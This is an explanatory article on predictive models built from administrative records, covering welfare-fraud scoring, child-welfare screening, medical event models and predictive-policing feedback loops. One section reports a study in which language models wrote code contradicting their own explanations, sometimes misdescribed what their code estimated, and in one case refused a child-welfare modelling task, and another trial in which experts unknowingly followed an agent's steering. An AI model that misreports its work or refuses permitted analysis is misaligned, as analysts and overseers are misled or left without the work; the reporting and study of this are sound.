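The analyst could instead train only on people the office investigated, which gives the correct 10 per cent for both groups. This works because the office chose at random. More generally, it works if Y∗ and S are independent given X, meaning that among people with the same features, those investigated were as likely to be committing fraud as the rest.

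Tips break that condition. Suppose all 100 investigations in group B followed tips from neighbours, and half the tips were right. The records would show 50 cases among 100 investigations in B and 40 among 400 in A. A model trained on the investigated people would rate B as five times as risky as A, even though the true rates are equal.

Many of the investigations behind Rotterdam's labels were targeted rather than random. Some followed anonymous tips, and others were theme studies, for example of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. According to internal documents that Braun and colleagues obtained, about half the people in the training data were marked for some illegality, compared with around 21 per cent in a random sample of claimants. A score of 0.5 therefore did not mean a 50 per cent chance of fraud.

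Rotterdam used only the ranking, so an error of this kind would do little harm if it raised every score by the same amount. The bigger worry is that it may have changed the order. If tips uncovered more fraud than theme studies, and more of the tips concerned women, the model would associate being a woman with fraud even if women and men cheated equally often. Braun and colleagues give this as a hypothetical example because they could not find out which groups the selection had distorted.

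People under 27 were almost missing from the training set. They made up 6.93 per cent of Rotterdam's claimants, so a representative set would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. Age was by far the most important feature in the model, which gave younger people higher scores partly on the evidence of those 52.

To see how individual features affected the score, Braun and colleagues made copies of the training data and changed one feature in each. In one copy, for instance, everyone was a man, and in another everyone was a woman. They ran both through the model and counted how many people scored in the top tenth, which they treated as the threshold for investigation.

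- Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land there, with all their other features unchanged.
- People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch.
- When they changed many features at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man.

These figures show what the model responded to, but not whether it was wrong about any group. Checking that would require the fraud labels, which the city withheld on privacy grounds.

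Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. If random investigations find an illegality 21 per cent of the time, those prompted by the model would find one roughly 32 per cent of the time. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell looked at the model's performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing". The code included a script to check whether any sex, age group or district was over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund story, the city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that claimants could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to biased results.

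### Children whose families got help

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls from people who suspect that a child is being neglected or abused. They either screen a case in, which starts an investigation and may bring the family services, or screen it out. To decide, they need to know how much danger the child would be in if they did nothing. But the county's records show what happened after workers decided, and they had sent help to many of the families.

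Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, give figures from an earlier analysis of the county's data. Workers screened in about half the cases, and someone reported the child again within six months in 25 per cent of all cases. The estimated rate would have been 30 per cent if workers had screened out every case, and 20 per cent if they had screened in every case. The average difference is modest, but a model has to rank families, and the effect on the ranking can be much larger. Here is an example with invented numbers:

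| | Family type A | Family type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share screened in | 80% | 20% |
| Reported again if screened in | 15% | 20% |
| Reported again if screened out | 50% | 25% |
| Reported again, all records | 22% | 24% |

The last row is the average of the two above it, weighted by how often workers made each decision. For type A it is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 50 = 22. A model trained on all the records would therefore rank type B as riskier, although type A is twice as risky if nobody steps in. A county that used this ranking to screen out cases would start with type A, the families its services had helped most.

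In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model, trained on hospital records, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients had done well because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care.

The solution that Zhang and Coston consider is to learn only from cases in which nobody intervened. Let T = 1 if workers screened a case in and T = 0 if they screened it out. Then:

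E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step replaces all families with features X by those among them that workers screened out. This is valid under *conditional ignorability*, the assumption that Y(0) and T are independent given X, so that among families that look the same in the records, workers were no more likely to screen in the ones in more danger. The second step uses *consistency*, the assumption that the recorded outcome for a family that workers left alone is its outcome without intervention. In the example, the screened-out families have rates of 50 and 25 per cent, which puts type A first.

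The formula also requires *overlap*, meaning that workers screened out at least some families with each combination of features for which the county wants a prediction. If they screen in every child whom a court has previously removed from home, the county has no records of what happens to such children without intervention. Finally, the formula requires *no interference*, meaning that a decision about one family does not change the outcome for another.

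An equivalent method averages over the whole population but counts each screened-out case as 1/p₀(X) cases and each screened-in case as zero. Here p₀(X) is the share of similar families that workers screened out. Of 100 type A families, workers screened out 20, and 10 of those were the subject of a new report. Each of the 10 counts as 1/0.2 = 5 families, so the estimate is 50 in 100, the same as before.

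Analysts can check overlap by counting cases, but they cannot check conditional ignorability from the records, because it depends on information that was never recorded. For example, a worker may screen in a case because of how frightened the caller sounded. Screened-out families with the same recorded features are then safer, and a model trained on them underestimates the danger to the screened-in families. Leaving out the screened-in cases therefore turns decision dependency into a problem of selective labels, which is an improvement only if the features capture most of what workers knew.

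The formula also does not reduce the gap between the proxy, a new report, and actual harm to a child. A report depends on a teacher or neighbour deciding to call, and a child can be harmed without anyone calling.

### How data scientists choose a target

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. It found that they mostly start with whatever data exist and look for a column, or a combination of columns, that will serve as an adequate measure. Textbooks on measurement describe the reverse order, in which a researcher defines a construct such as mathematical ability, designs a test for it and then collects scores. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used *bricolage* to mean making things from the materials at hand.

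The interviewees judged a possible target by five criteria: whether it was valid, simple, predictable from the available features, usable in other places, and achievable without too much data or effort. When a target failed one of these, they changed it, for instance by switching to another column or merging several outcomes into one. Some gave up on a project when no target met enough of the criteria. In earlier fieldwork, Samir Passi and Solon Barocas similarly spent eighteen months with a company's data science team and watched it repeatedly redefine its prediction task as it learned what data it had and which outcomes it could predict.

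Fifteen interviews can show how people reason, but not how often they settle for a poor target. They help explain why makers of health software found cost an attractive target. Insurers record cost for every patient in one unit, and claims data predict it well, whereas illness has no single measure. Predictability in particular can lead developers to choose the office's own decisions as the target, because officials make many of those decisions from the same information that the model later uses as features.

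Teams with the same purpose can also use different targets. Bach and colleagues note that employment services in Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands predict long-term unemployment, while Ireland's predicts whether someone will leave unemployment for a job. A claimant who leaves the register after eight months without finding work has a good outcome under the German definition but not under the Irish one.

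Guerdan and colleagues think this improvisation sometimes leads to good solutions that nobody would have planned, and they do not treat it as mere carelessness. They also think that advice which assumes analysts can collect the data they want will be of little use to those who can't.

### What language models do with the same problem

Analysts increasingly ask a language model to write the code for a predictive model, and the language model may then choose the target. Zhang and Coston tested whether it chooses well when past decisions affected the outcomes. They used three settings:

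- child-welfare screening, with invented records based on the Allegheny data, where the correct target is the risk of a new report if workers screen the case out;
- healthcare, with an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had published, where it is the cost of a patient's care without enrolment in a care-management programme;
- employment, with data from an American job-training experiment and a comparison group, where it is a person's earnings without the training.

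Zhang and Coston asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write Python code, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request contained a short task description, an explanation of the columns and ten sample rows. The request came in seven versions. The first had no further guidance. The next three described in everyday language how the intervention might affect outcomes and how people would use the predictions. Of these, one left the target implicit, one stated it briefly and one spelled it out. The fifth gave the target and the ignorability assumption in mathematical notation, the sixth told the model to train only on untreated cases and explained why, and the seventh combined the fifth and sixth.

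With 30 attempts per version and two variants of the child-welfare data, this produced 9,240 responses. Zhang and Coston counted the code as correct if it trained only on untreated cases, weighted those cases as described above, or used T as a feature and then set it to 0 for every prediction. These are the percentages of correct responses for three of the seven versions:

| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Employment | Healthcare |
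|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 78% | 2% |
| Setting described, target implicit | Older | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| Setting described, target implicit | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | Older | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Target, assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models can evidently apply the method without being taught it, since they did so almost every time they were given an everyday description of the situation. Without that description they usually did not, even though the explanation of the child-welfare columns mentioned that screened-in families received counselling, home visits and case management. In the child-welfare setting without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the correct target in 24 of 30 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7, GPT-6 Sol in 3, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none.

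In 28 of its 30 attempts, GPT-6 Astra explained that screening affects outcomes and that this matters for training, but then wrote code that trained on all the records. Without guidance, the newer models named the problem but left it in the code in 57 per cent of child-welfare responses, 40 per cent of healthcare responses and 14 per cent of employment responses. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that did this, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate the outcome without intervention. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would not know about the problem.

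False assurances were rarer. When the request described the setting in everyday language, 8.1 per cent of the older models' responses claimed to estimate the right target when the code did not, or misdescribed the code, compared with 2 of the newer models' 1,350 responses. The models were much worse at stating assumptions. When told simply to train on untreated cases, the older models named an assumption behind this method in 2.4 per cent of correct responses and the newer ones in 21.1 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes refused the child-welfare task, citing concerns about ranking individual families.

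The results without guidance need careful interpretation. In that version, the child-welfare request asked for a model to predict new reports and "inform future screening decisions". Predicting the recorded outcome satisfies the first part of the request, and only the second part implies a different target. The 2 per cent in healthcare is also less serious than it sounds, because only about 0.9 per cent of the patients in that dataset had enrolled in the programme. Training on everyone would therefore give nearly the same predictions for most people, except possibly the very sick. The choice of target matters a great deal in the child-welfare data, where about half the cases were screened in.

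Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best in employment because the job-training data are famous among economists who study cause and effect, and the models' training data may have included that literature. The healthcare data are also well known, but for the use of cost as a proxy. The newer models mentioned a related source in about a quarter of all their healthcare responses, yet they still got the target wrong without guidance.

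The researchers read the code but did not run it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, did most of the scoring, including scoring its own answers. In the main check on the newer models, it agreed with a human judge in 104 of 105 cases about whether the code had the right target.

Experts seem to leave many decisions, such as the choice of target, to their software, although a careful analyst could catch a wrong target before anyone uses the model. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 50 specialists in causal analysis used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether to expand or end the programme, and to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. One was the measure of success, which could be crop yield per hectare or yield relative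 to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The participants did not know about the coin flip, and the agent had instructions to argue honestly. Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. For the measure of success, Zhang and Coston put the figure at 92 per cent. When Herdagdelen and colleagues later asked participants to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

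KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor flaw and is unlikely to explain such a large effect. A more important limit is that both options were reasonable, so following the agent was never a mistake. Predicting recorded outcomes for child-welfare screening would be a mistake, and an expert might be more likely to resist an agent's suggestion to do so. Neither study gave analysts a model with the wrong target to see how many would notice.

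## What models learn from the codes themselves

The models in Rotterdam and Allegheny County each had a single label. Researchers now also train models on whole registries without choosing a label in advance. Such a model learns to predict a missing code or the next code in a person's record, so every code serves as a label. The analyst has less to decide about the target but depends more on the list of codes, which limits both the model's possible inputs and its possible predictions.

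### A life as a sequence of codes

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, an early example of a model that learns from administrative codes. It models Danish lives using national registers for 2008 to 2015. Each taxable payment or hospital contact is an event, represented by a short string of codes. A month's wages might have one code for the job (POS_9210 is "work with archiving and copying"), one for the employer's industry and one for the size of the payment.

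Nearly all these codes come from existing lists. Diagnoses follow ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organisation's International Classification of Diseases. The code S86, for instance, means an injury to a muscle or tendon of the lower leg, and further characters add detail. Savcisens and colleagues kept only the first three characters, which left 704 diagnoses. They also used 359 job types, 290 industries and 35 labour-market statuses, such as student, and divided incomes into 100 bands.

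The software gives each code a *vector*, here a list of 280 numbers, which means nothing at first. During training it hides some of the codes in a person's sequence, and the model computes another vector, h, from the codes that remain. The probability that the hidden code is v depends on how closely h matches v's own vector, e_v. Leaving out some rescaling, the formula is:

P(v) = exp(e_v · h) / Σ exp(e_w · h)

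The dot product e_v · h is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the sum runs over every code w in the vocabulary. After each wrong prediction the software adjusts the vectors slightly, so codes that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The software was not given the order of the income bands, but after training the vectors closest to that of the 59th band were those of the 58th and the 60th.

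A second round of training fits life2vec to a chosen outcome. Savcisens and colleagues used it to predict which people aged 35 to 55 would die in the four years from January 2016. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, life2vec scored 0.41. An older kind of neural network scored 0.37 on the same records, and actuarial life tables scored 0.06. The researchers call life2vec a prototype and rule out using it to judge individuals.

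### Three models of medical records

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that adapts the design behind chatbots and was trained on data from British volunteers. It takes as input a person's diagnoses in order, with the age at which each was first recorded, and outputs a daily rate λ for every disease and for death. The probability that disease j comes next is λⱼ divided by the sum of all the rates, and the expected wait until the next event is 1 divided by that sum. If one disease has a rate of 0.0002 and the other rates add up to 0.0008, that disease has a 0.2 probability of coming next, and the expected wait is 1,000 days. To simulate a future, the software draws an event from these rates, adds it to the record and repeats.

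*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a much larger model built by Epic, an American company that sells hospital record systems. Comet simulates many futures for each patient and uses the share in which an event occurs as that event's predicted probability. It splits the longer American version of an ICD-10 code into up to three pieces, so that related diagnoses share their first piece. The newest of the three models is Saga, a model of cancer patients that also takes in scans and tissue images (Li, Tian and Su, 2026, *Saga*).

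The usual score for these models is the AUC, the chance that a person who later had the outcome received a higher prediction than a person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Records | Vocabulary | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | 402,799 members of UK Biobank, a research cohort | 1,256 diagnoses, death, and a few facts such as sex and smoking | 0.76 on average across diagnoses, 0.70 ten years ahead |
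| Comet | 118 million patients in Epic's shared database | 7,105 codes and pieces of codes | 0.77 for readmission to hospital within 30 days |
| Saga | 461,370 patients with 12 kinds of cancer at 112 centres | Diagnoses, treatments and laboratory results in common codes, plus text and images | 0.88 for progression within a year, 0.86 in regions left out of training |

The models were scored on different tasks, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors already use, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test. Comet matched or beat purpose-built models on most of 78 tasks. The best purpose-built model for predicting readmission scored 0.72.

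In most of these tests, the outcome is an entry in the record. Comet had an AUC of 0.93 for chronic heart failure in patients whose cholesterol treatment had just changed. That figure measures how well Comet predicts that a doctor will enter one of the codes for the condition. Waxler and colleagues also tested whether Comet could flag a disease before its first diagnosis, but they note that they cannot tell whether an early flag was ahead of the doctors or only reflected tests the doctors had already ordered.

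### What has no code

The sum in the formula for P(v) covers only the vocabulary, so the model cannot predict anything outside it. Life2vec replaces rare codes with a single "unknown" token. Comet has codes for the 1,500 most common billed procedures, which make up 97.3 per cent of all procedures in the data. It cannot take the rest as input or predict them. Hospitals may also have chosen some of these billing codes with payment in mind.

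Missing rare procedures matters much less than missing things that no office records. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained models on registers covering about 4 million people, while others used survey answers from 987. The best register model identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of its positive predictions were correct. The best survey model identified 66 per cent, and 91 per cent of its positive predictions were correct.

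The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.59 for the register model and 0.76 for the survey model. Part of the gap arose because more people in the survey sample had children, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After the researchers matched the two samples on the share of people who had children, the survey model scored 0.63. When they ran both models on the same survey members, the register model made larger errors.

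The survey asked people whether they wanted a child and when. A model using only those answers scored 0.64 before any matching, and the best survey model got considerably worse without them. Dutch registers include income, addresses and family ties, but they have no code for wanting a child. More sophisticated models did not make up for the missing information. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below an ordinary set of decision trees.

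A model can still learn to predict something the codes don't record if the labels come from another source. Savcisens and colleagues used questionnaire answers from 9,794 Danes to train life2vec to predict responses to four items about extraversion, such as whether someone often speaks on behalf of a group. The model did better than guessing, so pay and hospital records contain some information about personality.

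### When the record is empty

A person with no code for diabetes may be healthy, may have undiagnosed diabetes, or may have a doctor whose files are not in the dataset. A model given only the codes present cannot distinguish these cases. Denmark's patient register covers hospital care, so someone whose family doctor treats her depression may have no diagnosis in it. Life2vec predicted deaths better for people with more health events on record.

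Delphi-2M was trained on UK Biobank, which combines hospital files, family doctors' files, death and cancer registers and participants' own reports, but does not have every source for every person. If someone's hospital file is missing, so is every diagnosis that only hospitals make. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, the model predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, for people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, or blood poisoning, which hospitals diagnose in 93 per cent of cases, the rate was eight times higher. Some of the difference arises because people who have been in hospital are sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that part of it comes from the way the data were assembled.

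Comet's builders left out thin records. They kept adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years, so the model learned mostly from people who see doctors regularly. Even these patients' records have gaps when they go to a hospital outside Epic's network.

Saga marks missing items as missing, so the model does not treat a missing scan as a normal one. Li and colleagues also store two dates for each event, when it happened and when its result became available, and use only results available at the time of prediction, so a biopsy result cannot influence a prediction dated before it came back. Marking a scan as missing does not record why nobody ordered it, though, and the model may learn from the doctors' choice as well as from the patient's condition.

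### A revised diagnosis code

When a medical classification changes, a model may treat the change in coding as a change in the patients. In a hypothetical example, code A covers 1,000 people with a chronic disease, 300 with severe cases and 700 with mild ones. A revision keeps A for the severe cases and gives the mild cases a new code, B, although nobody's health has changed.

| | Severe | Mild |
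|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 700 |
| Admitted to hospital within a year | 120 (40%) | 70 (10%) |
| Code before the revision | A | A |
| Code after the revision | A | B |
| Old model's forecast after the revision | 57 (19%) | 35 (5%) |

Before the revision, 190 of the 1,000 people with code A went into hospital each year, so a model that sees only this code learns a risk of 19 per cent. Afterwards it applies the same 19 per cent to the severe cases, which keep code A. Code B was not in its training data, so suppose it gives the mild cases the 5 per cent risk of the general population. It now forecasts 92 admissions, but there are still 190. In the records, disease A has become 70 per cent less common, and the risk of admission for people who have it has doubled.

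Retraining on one year from each side of the revision is of limited help. The data contain 310 admissions among 1,300 patients with code A, so the model learns a risk of 24 per cent, which is wrong for both years. A model that also takes in dates, as life2vec does, can learn that A's meaning has changed, but only once enough new records exist. If the analyst instead translates B back into A, the forecast returns to 190, which is correct in total, but severe and mild cases get the same score. *PORTER* (2026) represents coded events through language, to make hospital models easier to move between datasets. If the description of B resembles that of A, such a model has some basis for a prediction when B first appears.

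Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M on 1.93 million Danes. Danish diagnoses from before 1995 use ICD-8, so the team converted them to the newer ICD-10 with published tables. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar British test. The Danish data also had no information on weight, smoking or drinking, so it is impossible to say how much of this small loss was due to the conversion.

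### The groups an audit can compare

A fairness audit compares a model's errors across groups, for example by subtracting the share of ill patients it misses in one group from the share it misses in another. The auditor needs a column listing each person's group, and that column usually comes from the same records as the rest of the data.

Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of ill white patients, 10 per cent of ill Asian patients and 40 per cent of ill Native Hawaiians. Under the American standard of 1977, an auditor would have counted the last two groups together as "Asian or Pacific Islander". Native Hawaiians made up about 3 per cent of that category, so the share missed in it would be 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 40 = 10.9 per cent. The audit would show a gap of only 0.9 percentage points between the category and white patients, which would hide the 30-point gap between Native Hawaiians and white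 patients.

Life2vec has this problem in a cruder form, because its vocabulary has only two codes for origin, Denmark and everywhere else. Its builders found a large difference in accuracy between the two groups, but could not tell whether the model did badly for Swedes, for Syrians or for both. The audit of Delphi-2M used five ethnic groups, including "Asian or Asian British" and "Chinese". Comet has seven codes for race, but Waxler and colleagues did not report its accuracy for any subgroup.

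Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that fairness researchers too often apply the same methods whichever identity the group column records. American studies of race generally compare only Black and white people, and studies of gender compare men and women. These comparisons leave out multiracial and non-binary people, two groups that need to be handled differently from each other. An auditor might reasonably count multiracial people as part of another racial group or as a separate group, but counting non-binary people as men or women contradicts what the category means. The argument is conceptual, and Wang does not measure how many disparities such audits overlook.

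Adding groups makes each one smaller and its error rate less certain. Wang answers that an auditor needs only the groups that matter for the use in question. An auditor can also take group labels from another file or infer them, but the errors this introduces depend on the trait. Age changes predictably, but someone's gender may have changed since the other file was made.

### Distinctions finer than the codes

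The main counterargument is that a model isn't limited to what each code records on its own, because it reads the code together with everything around it. In the invented example, patients with severe cases probably saw more specialists and took stronger drugs. A model that also read the codes for those visits and drugs could have told severe cases from mild ones before anyone revised the classification.

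Trained models find relations that cut across the official lists. ICD-10 files Z95, the code for having a heart implant, in a different chapter from heart disease, but Life2vec placed it next to heart failure and two other heart conditions. Delphi-2M put diabetes close to the eye and nerve disorders that it causes. Comet had the harder task of distinguishing nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, which often look alike at first. In the year before diagnosis, the disease it flagged most often was the correct one. It did less well with joint diseases, flagging most patients for osteoarthritis whatever they turned out to have, perhaps partly because doctors' early diagnoses were imprecise.

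A missing code can be informative when a model predicts that it should be there. *A deep learning transformer model predicts high rates of undiagnosed rare disease* used hospital diagnoses from 436,407 UK Biobank participants, with each code entered as present or absent. A high score for someone without the diagnosis may mean that doctors missed the disease or that the model is wrong, and only an examination can show which.

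All of these recoveries depend on the distinction having left traces in other codes. Severe illness leaves many traces in prescriptions and appointments, but wanting a child apparently leaves few, since millions of Dutch records could not substitute for one survey question.

### Hundreds of outcomes, mostly unpredictable

If missing codes were the main obstacle, a dataset that researchers designed to cover what matters in people's lives should give much better predictions. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tested this broadly in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, published in October 2026. They used an American study that has followed children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000, with questions on parenting, friendships, health, money and school. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 features recorded up to age 9, training up to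 15,160 models for each outcome.

The models were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than predicting the average for everyone. The median across outcomes was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were fairly predictable, including the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). The elaborate models usually improved little on a regression using the single best feature, with a median gain in R² of 0.01 across all outcomes and 0.06 among the most predictable tenth. The gain for height was 0.29, but a regression on just two features, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9, did about as well as the elaborate model.

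This is evidence against the hope that richer categories alone would make lives predictable, but it is weaker evidence about registries, because a survey is not an administrative record. Cantrell and colleagues had 2,121 families, far too few to train something like Delphi-2M from scratch, and they did not test the newer sequence models. *LifeSentence* (2026), a language model trained on survey histories of about 65,000 people, beat traditional models across 18 tasks, so the choice of method may matter more than the October study could show. Adding data also has limits, since the best register model in the Dutch competition gained little beyond about 100,000 people.

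The forecasts also reached six years ahead, while American social services often want forecasts for the next few weeks or months, which may be easier to make. But the test was easier than agency use in another respect, because the models were trained and tested on children from the same cohort who answered at the same age. An agency trains a model on past cases and applies it to later ones, when the old patterns may no longer hold.

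## How acting on predictions changes the next round of records

Old patterns may stop holding for outside reasons, such as a recession, or because the agency acted on its own forecasts. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described how acting on a prediction can change the outcome in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. A *self-fulfilling prophecy* is a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In Merton's best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank cannot pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Merton added that the believers will cite what happened as proof that they were right from the start. He called the opposite case, a prediction that fails because people act on it, a "suicidal prophecy".

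A forecast can change what later appears in a patient's file without her knowing that the forecast exists, as long as a doctor acts on it. Similarly, a rumour can start a run on a bank that hasn't heard it, as long as depositors believe it.

A forecast can change later records in two main ways. Officials may use it to decide whom to look at, which changes the records even if everyone behaves as before, or how to treat people, which changes what happens to them. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call the first an *ML model feedback loop*, because the decision controls which cases the model trains on, and the second an *outcome feedback loop*. A lender can cause both. If it refuses someone a loan, it never learns whether he would have repaid. If it lends at a higher rate because he looks risky, the larger payments make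 him more likely to default. The paper's other three types cover decisions that change who applies, what people are like, or what their recorded features are.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Police records depend heavily on where police look. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites New York, where arrests for having marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. No model was involved, but a model trained on those arrests would have reflected the police strategy as well as people's behaviour.

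American police began to work seriously on forecasting models in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then the Los Angeles police chief, took up the idea with federal officials, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. One of the largest vendors was PredPol, whose software divided a city into small squares and told police which ones to patrol that day. Unusually, the company published its formula. For square n at time t, the predicted rate of crime is

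λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the square's long-run level of crime. The sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier crimes in the square. Each crime raises the forecast by θω at once, and the increase fades at a rate set by ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, half of it is gone after about a week. PredPol borrowed the idea from models of earthquake aftershocks. The formula contains no information about race, which the company presented as a safeguard, but both terms come from recorded crimes.

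*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied this formula to Oakland's records of drug crimes. For comparison, it combined a 2011 national health survey with a simulated population of the city to estimate how many drug users lived in each square. The estimated users were spread across Oakland, but the recorded drug crimes were concentrated around West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents had low incomes and were not white.

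The forecasts followed the records, and police using them would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate. Lum and Isaac then added feedback, with a 20 per cent chance that police would discover extra crimes in a square they had targeted that day. In this run, the formula assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being in the squares it had already chosen.

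PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not forecast drug crime and used crime reports rather than arrests. Others pointed out that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crimes happen. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports that had not led to an arrest. About 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She also argued that the feedback result would hold even if the map of users were wrong, because the extra crimes discovered in targeted squares would also distort perfectly representative records.

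That last argument is sound, but it depends on the extra discoveries, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They also had no forecasts that PredPol had made for a police force. The Markup (2021), a newsroom that investigates technology, explains that few independent studies of such software existed because the companies had not released their raw data.

### An urn with two colours

Danielle Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to its essentials in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They used a version of Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory. Imagine a city with two districts, A and B, and an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day:

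1. The police draw a ball and send their patrol to the district of that colour.
2. The patrol finds a crime with a probability that depends on the district's true crime rate.
3. If it finds one, the police put the ball back with another of the same colour. Otherwise they just put it back.

Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, and that the patrol finds one every day wherever it goes. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. Here is one possible run:

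| Day | Patrol goes to | Records in A and B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| 3 | B | 3 and 2 | 60% |
| 4 | A | 4 and 2 | 67% |
| 5 | A | 5 and 2 | 71% |

The first patrol went to A by chance, and this made later patrols more likely to go there. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less, and they settle. With this starting point, they are equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. So in half of all runs, one district ends up with at least three quarters of the patrols, and its records show at least three times as much crime as its neighbour's.

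A real police force starts with thousands of records, so chance has much less effect. If past over-policing had given A 60 per cent of a large set of records, its share would stay close to 60 per cent. When crime rates are equal, the urn on average keeps an old bias at the same size.

The bias is larger if the police always patrol the district with more records. Suppose district A starts with 11 records and district B with 10, and each day's patrol adds one record. After 100 days, A has 111 and B still has 10. PredPol's method was closer to this than to the urn, because it sent police only to the squares with the highest forecasts.

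Ensign and colleagues also proved that if crime is even slightly more common in A, all patrols will eventually go there, though this can take a very long time. Suppose each district starts with 10 records and luck plays no part. If crime is twice as common in A, then after 100 more discoveries A has about 90 records and the other district 30, so A gets three quarters of the patrols. If crime is only a tenth more common in A, reaching that share takes over two million records, and a police force would have changed its software long before then.

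Their correction counts discoveries less often in districts that the police visit more. After the patrol finds a crime, the police draw a second ball, and they add a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. Suppose A has 80 per cent of the balls. The patrol goes to A with probability 0.8, and its discovery then counts with probability 0.2, so the chance of a new ball for A is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The chance for B is also 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). Both sets of records now grow at the same speed, and A's share falls back towards 50 per cent. If crime were twice as common in A, A's records would grow twice as fast and it would end up with two thirds of the patrols. The same logic applies to weighting Allegheny County's screened-out families by how rarely workers screened out families like them.

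The correction requires police to know how likely they were to patrol each district. It also deals only with crimes that patrols discover. Residents report many crimes themselves, and Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the runaway effect but don't remove it. Reports can also depend on policing. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 per cent increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54 per cent rise in the rate at which people reported household thefts.

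The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018 by Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and two colleagues. Officers received the algorithm's forecasts on some days and human analysts' forecasts on others. The racial make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two conditions. This is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both relied on the same kind of police records, so the trial could not show whether those records had skewed both sets of forecasts.

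Los Angeles dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, had hired its engineers by then. SoundThinking sells its own patrol-planning software, so this kind of product is still available. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's.

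### Forecasts of death

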